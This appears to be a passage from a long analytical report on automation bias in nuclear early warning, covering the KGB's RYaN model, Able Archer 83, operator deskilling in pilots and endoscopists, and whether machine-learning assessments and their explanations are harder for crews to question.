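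Experiments on automation bias suggest that knowledge of the task helps more than general technical knowledge. The more experienced pathologists relied less on AI advice, but knowing about AI did not make the cadets and civilians less likely to follow wrong advice. Petrov's advantage was his specific knowledge of how Oko worked and what a launch looked like on its monitors.

Petrov later said he had a "funny feeling" in his gut. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition, he had more reason to trust that feeling about the satellite picture than about American intentions.

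Personality may also matter, since over-reliance was a fairly stable habit in the alien-medicine puzzles. But choosing officers only because they are willing to disagree with a computer would be risky, since some of them would also reject true warnings. A useful test would have to include simulated attacks as well as simulated faults, and penalise candidates who dismissed both.

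## The KGB's RYaN computer model and the 1983 war scare

Petrov could check the computer's alert against a satellite picture. The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, wanted warning of an attack before any missile left its silo, when there would be no such picture. In May 1981 its chairman, Yuri Andropov, secretly announced a programme called RYaN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". Officers abroad were to look for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear first strike. At headquarters, a computer model scored Soviet strength relative to that of the United States.

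Most public information about the model comes from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review that the US government released in 2015 with many passages blacked out. The Board never saw the model's data and relied on informants, most of whom the released text does not identify.

### How the model scored Soviet strength

The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s to track the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the overall balance of military, economic and political power. The KGB told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top leadership committee, that it could no longer assess this balance without a computer. About 200 KGB employees entered data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves. The software combined about 40,000 weighted elements,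 reportedly based on the factors that Soviet analysts thought had decided the Second World War.

The program fixed American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power on the same scale.

| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The score reported by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the country would be dangerously inferior |

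Some KGB officers had expected technological progress to raise the score, but it fell. The Board gives no actual score except 45, so we can't tell how fast it fell. If the score dropped below 40, the KGB and military leaders were to tell the politicians that they could not guarantee the country's security. One partly redacted passage suggests that the Soviet Union would then have attacked first within a few weeks. But the Board found no evidence that the Politburo made any plans based on the scores, and the model was apparently separate from the military's operational plans.

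A score of 45 looks like a measurement, but a modest error could have pushed it across a threshold. Suppose the model worked roughly as a ratio:

score = 100 × (Soviet power / American power).

Overestimating American power by one eighth would then turn a true score of 45 into 40, and overestimating it by a third would turn a safe 60 into 45. With 40,000 elements, random errors would mostly cancel out. But analysts who all believed that the United States was pulling ahead would tend to make errors in the same direction, and adding more elements would not remove those errors. The weights also depended on judgment, since somebody had to decide how much a missile counted relative to a year's economic growth. A Politburo member who saw only the final number could not have known how much it depended on such choices.

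KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack once it had decisive superiority, and the model's thresholds relied on that assumption. A stagnating Soviet economy therefore appeared in the results as a growing danger of war. Even a perfect measure of power would not have shown whether the United States intended to attack, and the model could not test the analysts' assumption. The United States had not attacked in the late 1940s, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons, which was some evidence against it.

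### Reports made to order

In February 1983, Moscow sent the KGB's London station a list of 20 tasks, according to Schaefer, Jones and Fischer in *Forecasting Nuclear War*. Officers were to check the level of blood in blood banks, watch the heads of churches and banks, and identify places where officials might shelter. They had to report every two weeks, even if they found nothing new.

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence, called RYaN "a vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment". Officers had to report alarming information even if they did not believe it. These reports alarmed headquarters, which asked for more.

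The Advisory Board gives examples from March 1984. The London station found a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise and sent it to Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". A junior officer sent another urgent message after hearing a BBC report. The station also reported a local campaign for blood donors because Moscow had asked about blood drives, and headquarters praised this report as especially interesting. KGB stations did not normally name their specific sources, so an analyst in Moscow might not have known that a secret cable was based on a newspaper story.

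Most officers in London had become sceptical by then. Two had already complained to the station chief in 1983 that Moscow was wrong to expect an attack. They thought the station's alarmist reports were partly to blame.

Hospitals always need blood, so a blood drive has a likelihood ratio close to one, and ten reports of blood drives should barely change the estimated chance of an attack. But if an analyst assumed that each report was 1.5 times as likely before an attack as at other times, and that all ten were independent, together they would multiply the odds of an attack by about 58. A computer would do this multiplication correctly, but the answer would be worthless because the analyst's assumptions were wrong.

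Some KGB officials recognised part of the problem. In August 1984, Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, discussed RYaN with the East German service headed by Markus Wolf. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records Shapkin's warning that many Western measures could deceive them. About a third of Western nuclear forces were always on high alert, so a surprise attack might not require all the preparations on the KGB's list. Many of the list's indicators could therefore appear in peacetime, and few before a real attack. Shapkin wanted to keep only those that an attacker could not avoid.

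The KGB had also decided to give its stations tasks derived from the list instead of the list itself, partly to avoid boilerplate reports. This may have helped a little, but an officer could still infer from a task what headquarters hoped to find.

By 1986 the catalogue contained 292 indicators, and the East Germans reported that they could cover 226 of them to some degree. Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer who studied the files, found no sign that either service had ranked the indicators or given them numerical weights. The files also do not show how many indicators would have signalled an attack.

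This is hard to reconcile with the Board's account of 40,000 weighted elements, unless the name RYaN covered two tools, one that scored the long-term balance of power and another meant to detect preparations for an attack. There is other evidence that a scoring model existed. The CIA's *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997), also by Fischer, reports that the KGB used a computer program several years old for an assessment in early 1981. Gordievsky described a large model with numbers and relative weights, but said it was in the Ministry of Defence. The Board writes that trivial reports entered the database, but doesn't say whether they affected the score. The Soviet economy and American rearmament may have contributed much more to the fall to 45 than reports about blood donors did.

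### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In the scenario, Soviet forces had invaded West Germany using chemical weapons, and NATO eventually responded with nuclear strikes. The 1983 exercise used new release procedures and simulated moving forces from normal readiness through several levels of alert, whereas earlier versions had kept them at a single level. It came at the end of a much larger series of exercises, for which the United States had flown 16,000 troops to Europe, and just before new American missiles were due to arrive in West Germany.

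The Advisory Board considered the Soviet military reaction unprecedented for this exercise. Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, while other flying stopped from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them. Air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* quotes a memo in which Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, wrote that on 9 November photographs showed fully armed MiG-23 fighters on air-defence alert at an East German base.

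Perroots saw signs of the Soviet alert during the exercise, but American forces did not raise their own alert level in response. The Board thought this decision was right but that the officers had acted on instinct, because nobody had told them that Soviet leaders might fear an attack. A matching American alert would have given Soviet commanders a real sign of danger alongside the simulated ones.

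### Did Soviet leaders expect an attack?

The Board concluded that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" that the exercise was cover for an attack, but that the depth of their concern was hard to judge. American intelligence had detected no large-scale preparations for war, but the Board thought it might have missed them.

Nate Jones, who edited a collection of documents on the exercise, is more confident, arguing that the Soviet Union feared it "could potentially be an actual planned nuclear attack". In *Forecasting Nuclear War*, he points out that the exercises included several things on the KGB's list of indicators, such as large troop airlifts, protective clothing and changes in communications. But the surviving list dates from November 1984, a year later, and the KGB could have added some of these indicators because of what it saw in 1983.

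A statement by the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, is better evidence because he made it just after the exercise. He warned that NATO exercises "are becoming increasingly difficult to distinguish from a real deployment", according to the National Security Archive (2018). This shows that a senior leader was worried about exercises in general, or wanted others to be, but not that he mistook this one for an attack.

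The historian Simon Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Soviet leaders never believed an attack was imminent. He draws on East German and Czechoslovak archives and interviews with former Soviet officials. East German officers knew the outline of the exercise scenario in advance, including its nuclear phase, and wrote that it did not reflect NATO's view of the real situation. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. An officer of the Soviet General Staff recalled that the Staff listened to NATO's nuclear communications and expected to recognise a real order to release weapons.

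The Politburo discussed only domestic business when it met on 15 November, although it had held an emergency meeting in September after Soviet forces shot down the Korean airliner. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, later said the exercise never came to the Politburo's attention.

Miles also shows that the RYaN warning system was unfinished. About a month before the exercise, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told the East Germans that the central decisions about the system had not yet been made. In *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, Colom Piella (2024) similarly argues that RYaN began as a test of computers in intelligence analysis and did not start to become operational until 1984.

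This is strong evidence that a RYaN computer did not raise the alarm in November 1983. It is weaker evidence that Soviet leaders were calm, because they could have been afraid without a working computer, and KGB officers were already collecting reports for RYaN. Colom Piella acknowledges that some of the military movements still lack a satisfactory explanation.

One of Miles's arguments depends on an uncertain date. He writes that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to nuclear use, when commanders who feared an attack should have been most alert. The Board says only that the alert had apparently ended by 11 November. Elsewhere in the same article, Miles gives 7 to 11 November as the period involving nuclear use, which would mean the two events did not fall on the same day. He also argues that the General Staff would not have dismissed September's satellite alarm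 so quickly if it had expected an attack, but it may have done so because it distrusted the new satellites.

The testimony on both sides has weaknesses. Gordievsky said that on 8 or 9 November he saw a telegram implying that the countdown to a first strike might have begun. Nobody has found a copy, and KGB officers then in Washington do not remember one. He was also working in London, far from the leaders whose fears he described. Retired officials, for their part, may prefer to remember having been calm. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior officer of the General Staff, dismissed Gordievsky's story in 1991 and said that nobody had considered war imminent, but the Board cites a report that Akhromeyev himself called war "imminent" in 1984.

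Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, present a 1995 study which found that American analysts had underestimated Soviet fears of a first strike. Miles quotes one of the generals interviewed for that study, who remembered great tension in 1983 but no war scare. These accounts are compatible, because Soviet leaders could have feared an eventual American attack without believing one was imminent.

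That seems the most likely explanation. Some commanders took real precautions, but no public evidence shows that the leadership was preparing to strike first. The relevant Soviet archives remain largely closed, so new documents could change this assessment.

The Board's criticism of American analysts holds however the dispute is resolved. In May 1984 the analysts wrote that they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. The Board wanted them to estimate how likely each explanation was and how much harm would follow if they wrongly rejected it. Even if the analysts had thought genuine Soviet fear unlikely, the possible harm could have justified a modest precaution, such as making the next exercise less realistic.

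### How much the computer contributed

There is little public evidence that the score caused automation bias among Soviet leaders. The Board suspected that a numerical model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. This is plausible, but nobody has identified a decision that a leader made because of the score.

Some evidence suggests that Soviet leaders did not believe the model's central assumption. In 1981 Andropov privately told the East German security minister that the United States was "preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a war". In May 1983 Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko told the Politburo that the Americans would not dare to use nuclear missiles without sufficient reason. Wolf later called RYaN a burdensome waste of time. Even Gordievsky said Soviet intelligence professionals did not take the warning system seriously.

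Fear's influence on the programme is much easier to trace. Many Soviet leaders remembered Germany's surprise attack in 1941, and the KGB's indicators included signs of slow mobilisation, such as the mass slaughter of livestock. These signs would have been more useful for detecting a war that took weeks to prepare than an attack by missiles already on alert. Andropov's KGB decided what to look for and rewarded officers who found it. People could have made these mistakes with paper files, although a computer score made the weak evidence behind it harder to see.

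A better test would have been to ask sources who could report good news as easily as bad, such as the East German spy at NATO headquarters, who could see whether the alliance was preparing for war. Analysts could also have kept the original source attached to every report and recorded how often each indicator appeared in ordinary weeks, which would have shown them that a blood drive was not unusual.

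RYaN outlasted the fears that had produced it. Vadim Bakatin, the KGB's last chairman, said the programme had been reduced to regular reports that no country intended to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union in the next few days. In September 1987, a report on signs of a sudden nuclear attack included news that NATO would eliminate some of its missiles. The KGB did not end the programme until late 1991, about a month before the Soviet Union collapsed.

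## How automation erodes the skill to read raw data

A Politburo member had no practical way to check the KGB's score, but missile-warning crews can compare their software's output with raw data, meaning the sensor picture or signal before software has interpreted it. Petrov could use the satellite picture because he had watched many test launches on the same monitors. An officer who has mostly watched software classify launches may not be able to interpret the same picture.

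### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) how operators of industrial plants lose this kind of knowledge. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, then leave a person to supervise and take over if something goes wrong. That person no longer does the work. But people develop this kind of knowledge only by acting on it and seeing the result, and they retrieve it easily only if they use it often.

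Supervisors also lose track of what the system is doing. Someone controlling a plant by hand has a running picture of its current state and what it will do next. Building that picture takes time, and Bainbridge noted that operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to do it. A supervisor who suddenly has to take over has no such picture. The plant is probably also behaving abnormally, so the job demands more skill than usual from someone who has had less practice.

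Psychologists call this state out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity. The supervisor may have lost track of the current situation, lost the skill to deal with it, or both. An operator can lose track within a single shift and catch up with some time to look around, but lost skill takes much longer to rebuild. Missile crews have about three minutes to give their assessment, which leaves little time even to catch up on the situation.

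Bainbridge also doubted that people could properly supervise a computer installed because it did the job better than they did. If it processes more data than they can, and does so faster, they cannot repeat its work and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. This objection is strongest when the person and the computer have the same data. A warning crew can check a different sensor. An empty radar screen may count against an infrared detection even if nobody on the crew could reproduce the software's calculation, but the crew must know when the radar should have detected something.

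The damage may take years to appear. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills they had learned by running the plants manually, and that their successors would never acquire those skills. She also pointed out that frequent alarms give operators practice, so the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training.

### Losing track of the situation

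In 1995 the researchers Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes decisions from stored rules, and studied how people took over after it failed. Those with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to decide. People who had kept more control over the task lost less of their awareness of what was happening.

Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. A person watching a machine decide may see the same information as someone making the decision, but not work out what it means. If they are right, giving warning crews part of the assessment to do themselves will help more than telling them to pay closer attention.

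Endsley later became chief scientist of the US Air Force. Her office's report, *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), lists this loss of awareness among the known problems of automation. It adds that decision aids often slow people down and improve their accuracy less than designers hoped. In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley described a conundrum in which operators become less aware of the situation, and less likely to be able to take over, as automation becomes more capable and reliable.

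### What airline pilots forget

Airline pilots have supervised automation for decades, so they offer a better test of lost skill than a laboratory task learned that day. Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and took away different parts of the automation (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). In some tests the pilots flew by hand using only the basic instruments. In others they navigated without the flight computer, or dealt with faulty instruments after the researchers had secretly disabled the warnings.

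| Task | Significant errors |
|---|---|
| Hand-flying: staying on course during arrival | 1 of 48 |
| Hand-flying: holding altitude during arrival | 5 of 48 |
| Navigation: following the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Navigation: locating the point at which to abandon a landing | 7 of 16 |
| Navigation: flying the correct heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 |
| Faulty altimeter: straying more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude | 12 of 16 |
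| Faulty heading indicator: straying from the assigned heading | 6 of 16 |

The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, even though only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the display that shows them how to steer turned off. They were much worse at keeping track of where they were and what came next, and only one completed the navigation test without an error of this kind. A 1971 experiment had found the same pattern. After four months without flying, pilots retained well-learned hand-eye skills but had lost much of their ability to remember procedures, picture their position and recognise abnormal situations.

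All 16 pilots said something when the altimeter went wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters in the cockpit. All five strayed from their altitude, as did seven of the eleven who checked. Noticing the fault was therefore easier than responding to it correctly. A missile-warning officer could likewise sense that an alert looked strange but fail to consult the sensor that would show whether it was real.

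Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots' thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time when the flight computer was navigating, compared with 5 percent when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). This fits the idea that people keep a skill by following the automation's work closely, but with only 16 pilots the correlation is uncertain, and less able pilots might simply be easier to distract.

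The experiment had no comparison group of pilots who had kept practising, and nobody had tested the same pilots years earlier, so it cannot show exactly how much skill the pilots lost because of automation. But all 16 had trained thoroughly in the older method of navigation and none still practised it, so forgetting is the most likely explanation for many of the errors. Interpreting sensor data is much closer to navigation than to steering, and is probably as easy to forget as navigation.

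### Doctors who use AI to find growths

Evidence about AI and lost skill comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In late 2021 four Polish clinics introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, then used it on some days and not on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in roughly the three months before the software was introduced with those they performed without it in the three months after.

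Before the introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of examinations (226 of 795). Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 percent (145 of 648). The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

This was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that the extra work may have left doctors tired or short of time. But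 the examination counts exclude the screening that had stopped, so the total workload may have grown much less.

A change in the patients seems a more serious possibility. The age adjustment only distinguished patients under 60 from those 60 or over, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. If the software helped and the patients were similar, that rate should have risen. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors' unaided performance had declined so much that AI looked more useful than it was, but the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas.

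Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Doctors who had fallen into the habit of searching less carefully would miss the same growths, but the habit should be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. To test what happens once the software is gone, the researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in each period.

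| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI may weaken unaided performance only while doctors are still using it for other patients, as they were in Poland. If so, the risk would remain at a warning centre, where the software runs every day and people need to notice its occasional mistakes. The trial also does not rule out a real loss among the experienced doctors, since its confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28 percent to about 23 percent.

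A Japanese study is harder to reconcile with the Polish result, because its doctors also worked both with and without AI. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 colonoscopies at one centre that had installed AI in half its examination rooms. Over three years, detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. But the study was not randomised, and skill gained from three years of ordinary experience could have hidden a modest loss.

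These studies also do not settle whether AI can teach. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI, but the adjusted results show no clear benefit after it was removed. Those doctors had gained well over a year of experience by then and might have improved anyway. To tell whether AI speeds up learning or slows it down, a trial would need a comparison group of trainees who never used it.

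*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. The Norwegian and Japanese results count against that study, so the case that a few months of AI use erodes expert skill is weak. The pilots' experience is a better guide to what may happen to warning crews over a career.

### What a warning crew could lose

An infrared satellite records where a heat source is and how its brightness changes, while a radar tracks an object's position and speed. An analyst who can see both sets of data can check whether they agree and whether the evidence develops as it would in a real launch. Neither check is possible with only a single confidence score. Crews used checks like these to reject the false warning of an attack in June 1980.

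A fused score also hides the assumptions used to combine the evidence. In the earlier example of a radar-confirmed warning, the 91 percent held only if the radar and the satellite made mistakes independently. An officer who sees only "91 percent" has no reason to look for a shared fault that would bring the chance back down towards 1 percent. If machine learning produced the score, the officer may be unable to work out from the software how it was reached.

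Warning crews routinely review harmless launches, so they have far more real events to learn from than pilots have instrument failures. But when software labels a launch first, crews mostly practise reading labels rather than sensor data. Faults are rarer than launches and give much less practice, and crews have had no real nuclear attack to learn from. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on how people retain skills, notes that some soldiers must stay ready for tasks that may never arise for real during their careers.

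The US military does not appear to publish how often its warning crews classify a launch from sensor data alone, or how accurately they do it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the skill has declined.

### Manual practice, fault drills and raw displays

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. The flight-simulator experiments support this as a way to restore attention, but the evidence that it preserves skill over years is less direct. Pilots' cognitive skills fade within months of disuse, so they presumably need regular practice. None of Casner's pilots practised the older method of navigation, so the experiment could not show how much practice would be enough.

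During a routine launch, one officer at a warning centre could classify the event from the sensor data before seeing the software's label, while the rest of the crew worked normally. The officer would soon find out whether the classification was right, and the command would build a record of how well its people read raw data. The exercise would keep officers practised at recognising launches but would do less to prepare them for a fault.

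Drills with simulated faults could fill that gap, though the evidence for them is mixed. Seven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings, and they did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures. The sample was also too small to rule out a modest benefit. Bainbridge argued that since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, training should teach general strategies. A warning crew, for example, could learn to ask which independent sensor should have detected a real attack by now.

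She also warned against making a computer fail more often to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Tao's participants did follow bad advice less often after seeing the AI fail once, but this may reflect the distrust she warned about. Instructors could reduce the risk by telling crews after each drill that the fault was simulated and how often the live system fails. No published experiment seems to have tested whether this works.

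Either kind of practice is useful in a real alert only if the raw data stays on display. Bainbridge mentions a proposal to wire the main displays directly to the instruments, so that operators would not depend on the computer for essential information. The direct sensor feeds of 1980 served much the same purpose. But Skitka's students still followed wrong instructions with accurate gauges in front of them, and five of the pilots never looked at the working altimeters.

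Checking raw data also takes time. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. During a missile warning, one officer could examine the sensor picture while another handled the software's assessment.

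## Whether machine-learning assessments are harder to question than sensor displays

Suppose those two officers disagree because the sensor picture looks nothing like a missile launch but the software rates an attack as highly likely. To overrule the software within minutes, the crew needs evidence from another source, knowledge of how the software fails, and an explanation of its rating that they can check. They also need the authority to reject the rating and some protection if they turn out to be wrong.

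### Three kinds of verdict

A radar track is a series of measured positions, so an officer can judge whether a missile could move that way. A rule-based algorithm applies conditions that programmers wrote, such as a minimum brightness. Engineers build a learned model by adjusting a very large number of internal settings until its outputs match the labels on examples they have collected, so nobody writes the rule it applies.

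| | Radar track | Rule-based algorithm | Learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | A satellite | Another sensor, if the crew can see its data | The same, unless the model already combines all the sensors |
| Knowledge of failures | Physics and long experience | Engineers can trace a faulty rule, often only after a false alarm | Tests show how often it fails, but not which new input will make it fail |
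| A reason to check | Position and speed over time | The condition that the data met, if the display shows it | Often just a score or an approximate explanation |
| Standing to object | Depends on rank and procedure | Depends on rank and procedure | The same, but an officer may struggle to justify overruling a model with a better record than the crew's |

A sensor and a model differ less than the table suggests, because radar also relies on software to determine which echoes belong to one object. In 1979 the radar at Mount Hebo produced a track that looked like a missile but was not one.

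### Why a learned model could be harder to overrule

*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) describes three weaknesses of machine learning that matter for nuclear warning. A model's accuracy in tests is a statistical average, so it does not predict how the model will respond to a particular signal. Researchers looking for weaknesses have found inputs that cause models to make mistakes a person would easily avoid. People often cannot tell how a model reached its output.

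Mistakes that no person would make are especially hard for a crew to catch. Officers check faint or ambiguous signals most carefully, but a model may misclassify a signal that looks routine, and its confidence score may not alert them. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) used a model whose confidence scores were a poor guide to how often it was right, which they call a common problem with neural networks. They corrected the scores using a separate set of examples with known answers. Such a correction can fail if later cases differ from those examples.

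Missile-warning sensors have recorded many test and space launches, so engineers can train a model to recognise a launch and check whether it does. But nobody has recorded a nuclear missile attack, so a model meant to tell an attack from a test must learn from simulations or from combined recordings of single launches. A real attack could differ from this training data in ways nobody anticipated, and an enemy could use a new missile or try to disguise the launch. The model might also learn to rely on quirks of the simulator.

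The programmers of rule-based software have never seen an attack either. However, their assumptions are written down, so other engineers can question them, and some rest on physics that applies to any missile. For example, software can calculate a warhead's landing point from its position and speed without examples of earlier attacks.

Engineers can test for false alarms more easily, because harmless events are plentiful, but rare errors take a long time to rule out. If a system runs for *N* years without a false warning, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the rate of false warnings is about 3/*N* a year. Showing that the rate is below one per century would therefore take about 300 years without a false warning. Even if a system gave no false warnings on recordings of all 65 years of American missile warning, that would only show that they occur less than about once every 22 years.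 This limit applies to rule-based software too, but engineers can also inspect its rules for faults that have not yet caused a false alarm.

### Older software was opaque too

Officers who used older systems could rarely see how the software reached its results. Oko gave Petrov a reliability rating, and he could doubt it partly because he had worked on the software. In June 1980 the Strategic Air Command's screen showed a missile count but not the source of the count. For an officer at a console, a rule written into the software but not shown on the display is about as hard to question as a neural network.

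Written rules help the engineers who maintain a warning system more than the crews who use it. After the Soviet false alarm of July 1978, someone could find the wrongly stored boundary, correct it and tell crews. Engineers can retrain a learned model on the case it got wrong, but they may never learn what caused the error or which similar cases the model would still get wrong.

Machine-learning models might also give crews fewer false assessments to question. Agahi expects they could filter out false missile tracks, compare new signals with earlier launches, and spot unusual readings from a faulty sensor. In 1980, the American satellite system was already comparing signals with earlier launches.

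Better filtering could make warnings more reliable. In the earlier example, a satellite system gave one true warning and 100 false ones in a century. If a model removed 90 of the false warnings and kept the true one, the chance that a warning was true would rise from 1 percent to about 9 percent. But without data from real attacks, nobody can be sure the filter would keep the true one.

Fault detection would have helped with some past alarms but not others. In June 1980 the sensors were working, but a chip failed in equipment that sent messages to the command posts, so a model that monitored only sensor readings would have detected no fault. The Soviet satellite in 1983 also seems to have worked, and to have detected real reflected light. A model might have recognised the reflection if its training data had included similar ones, but the system had been in service for less than a year.

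Agahi doubts that a model could judge whether a launch is a threat, because that judgment depends on political and military context the model may lack. If she is right, machine learning is better suited to detecting missiles than to estimating the chance of an attack.

### When one model combines every sensor

The Pentagon's planned synthesis engine would combine several kinds of sensor data in one alert. Two weak signals may together reveal a missile that neither would reveal alone, but combining them in one model can destroy the independence that makes a second sensor valuable.

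Suppose a satellite warning is 1 percent likely to be true, and a radar confirms 99 percent of real attacks. The radar would also wrongly confirm one satellite false alarm in 1,000, unless the cause of the false alarm also affects the radar, in which case it would always confirm.

| Satellite false alarms whose cause also affects the radar | False alarms that the radar confirms | Chance of a real attack after confirmation |
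|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | About 1 in 90 | 48% |
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10 | 9% |

In all three cases the officer would see two sensors agreeing. If only one false alarm in 100 had a cause that affected both sensors, the chance that the attack was real would fall from 91 percent to less than half.

A single model can create such a shared cause even if the sensors are independent. In its training data, a strong infrared signal and a radar track would nearly always occur together. After a false infrared detection by a satellite, the model might therefore give a high score to a faint radar echo that it would otherwise score low. An officer would take the high score as confirmation from the radar, even though it came mostly from the satellite data.

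Engineers could avoid this by processing each sensor's data with a separate program, giving neither program the other's output, and displaying both results. Ideally, they would also train the programs on separately collected data. However, two separate programs would miss some faint missiles that a combined model would detect. A military command could also run the combined model and look more closely when it detects something, without counting its output as confirmation.

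Separate scores may also encourage people to check an AI's assessment. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies, including one in which 93 people used an AI dashboard to select job candidates. Participants checked the AI's assessment less when the dashboard gave one overall score than when it gave separate scores for education, skills and personality, but their decisions were no worse.

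### Whether explanations help

If crews cannot see how a model produced its assessment, engineers could add an explanation. Bansal and colleagues tested such explanations with 1,626 participants, who either judged whether reviews were positive or answered law-school admission questions. The AI was about as accurate as people working alone. It always gave a recommendation and a confidence score, and some participants also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or a short written argument.

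Explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy. On beer reviews, unaided people scored 82 percent and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence scored 89 percent, and those who also saw the words behind its answer scored 88 percent. The explanations tended to improve accuracy when the AI was right and reduce it when the AI was wrong, because people accepted more of its advice in both cases. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there unaided.

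Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing functions, which are obstacles meant to make people think before accepting advice. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which high-carbohydrate ingredient to replace, with advice from a simulated AI that identified the right one 75 percent of the time. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice.

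| | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy people lost by having its advice, but it did not improve their overall score. The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment provides no evidence that answering first works better than waiting.

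Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) obtained a more encouraging result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, so explanations help only if they make checking much easier than doing the task alone. Across five studies, 731 people looked for the exit from a maze with help from an AI whose accuracy was usually 80 percent. The AI explained its answer by highlighting a path, which passed through a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

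The highlighted path made people less likely to follow wrong advice in the largest mazes, where finding the exit unaided was hard work, but not in the small or medium ones. Written directions such as "left, up, right" worked no better than no explanation. When the path changed colour after crossing a wall, nobody followed the wrong advice. Only 15 people saw that version, and each received wrong advice about three times, so the true rate could still be several percent. People also followed wrong advice less often when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

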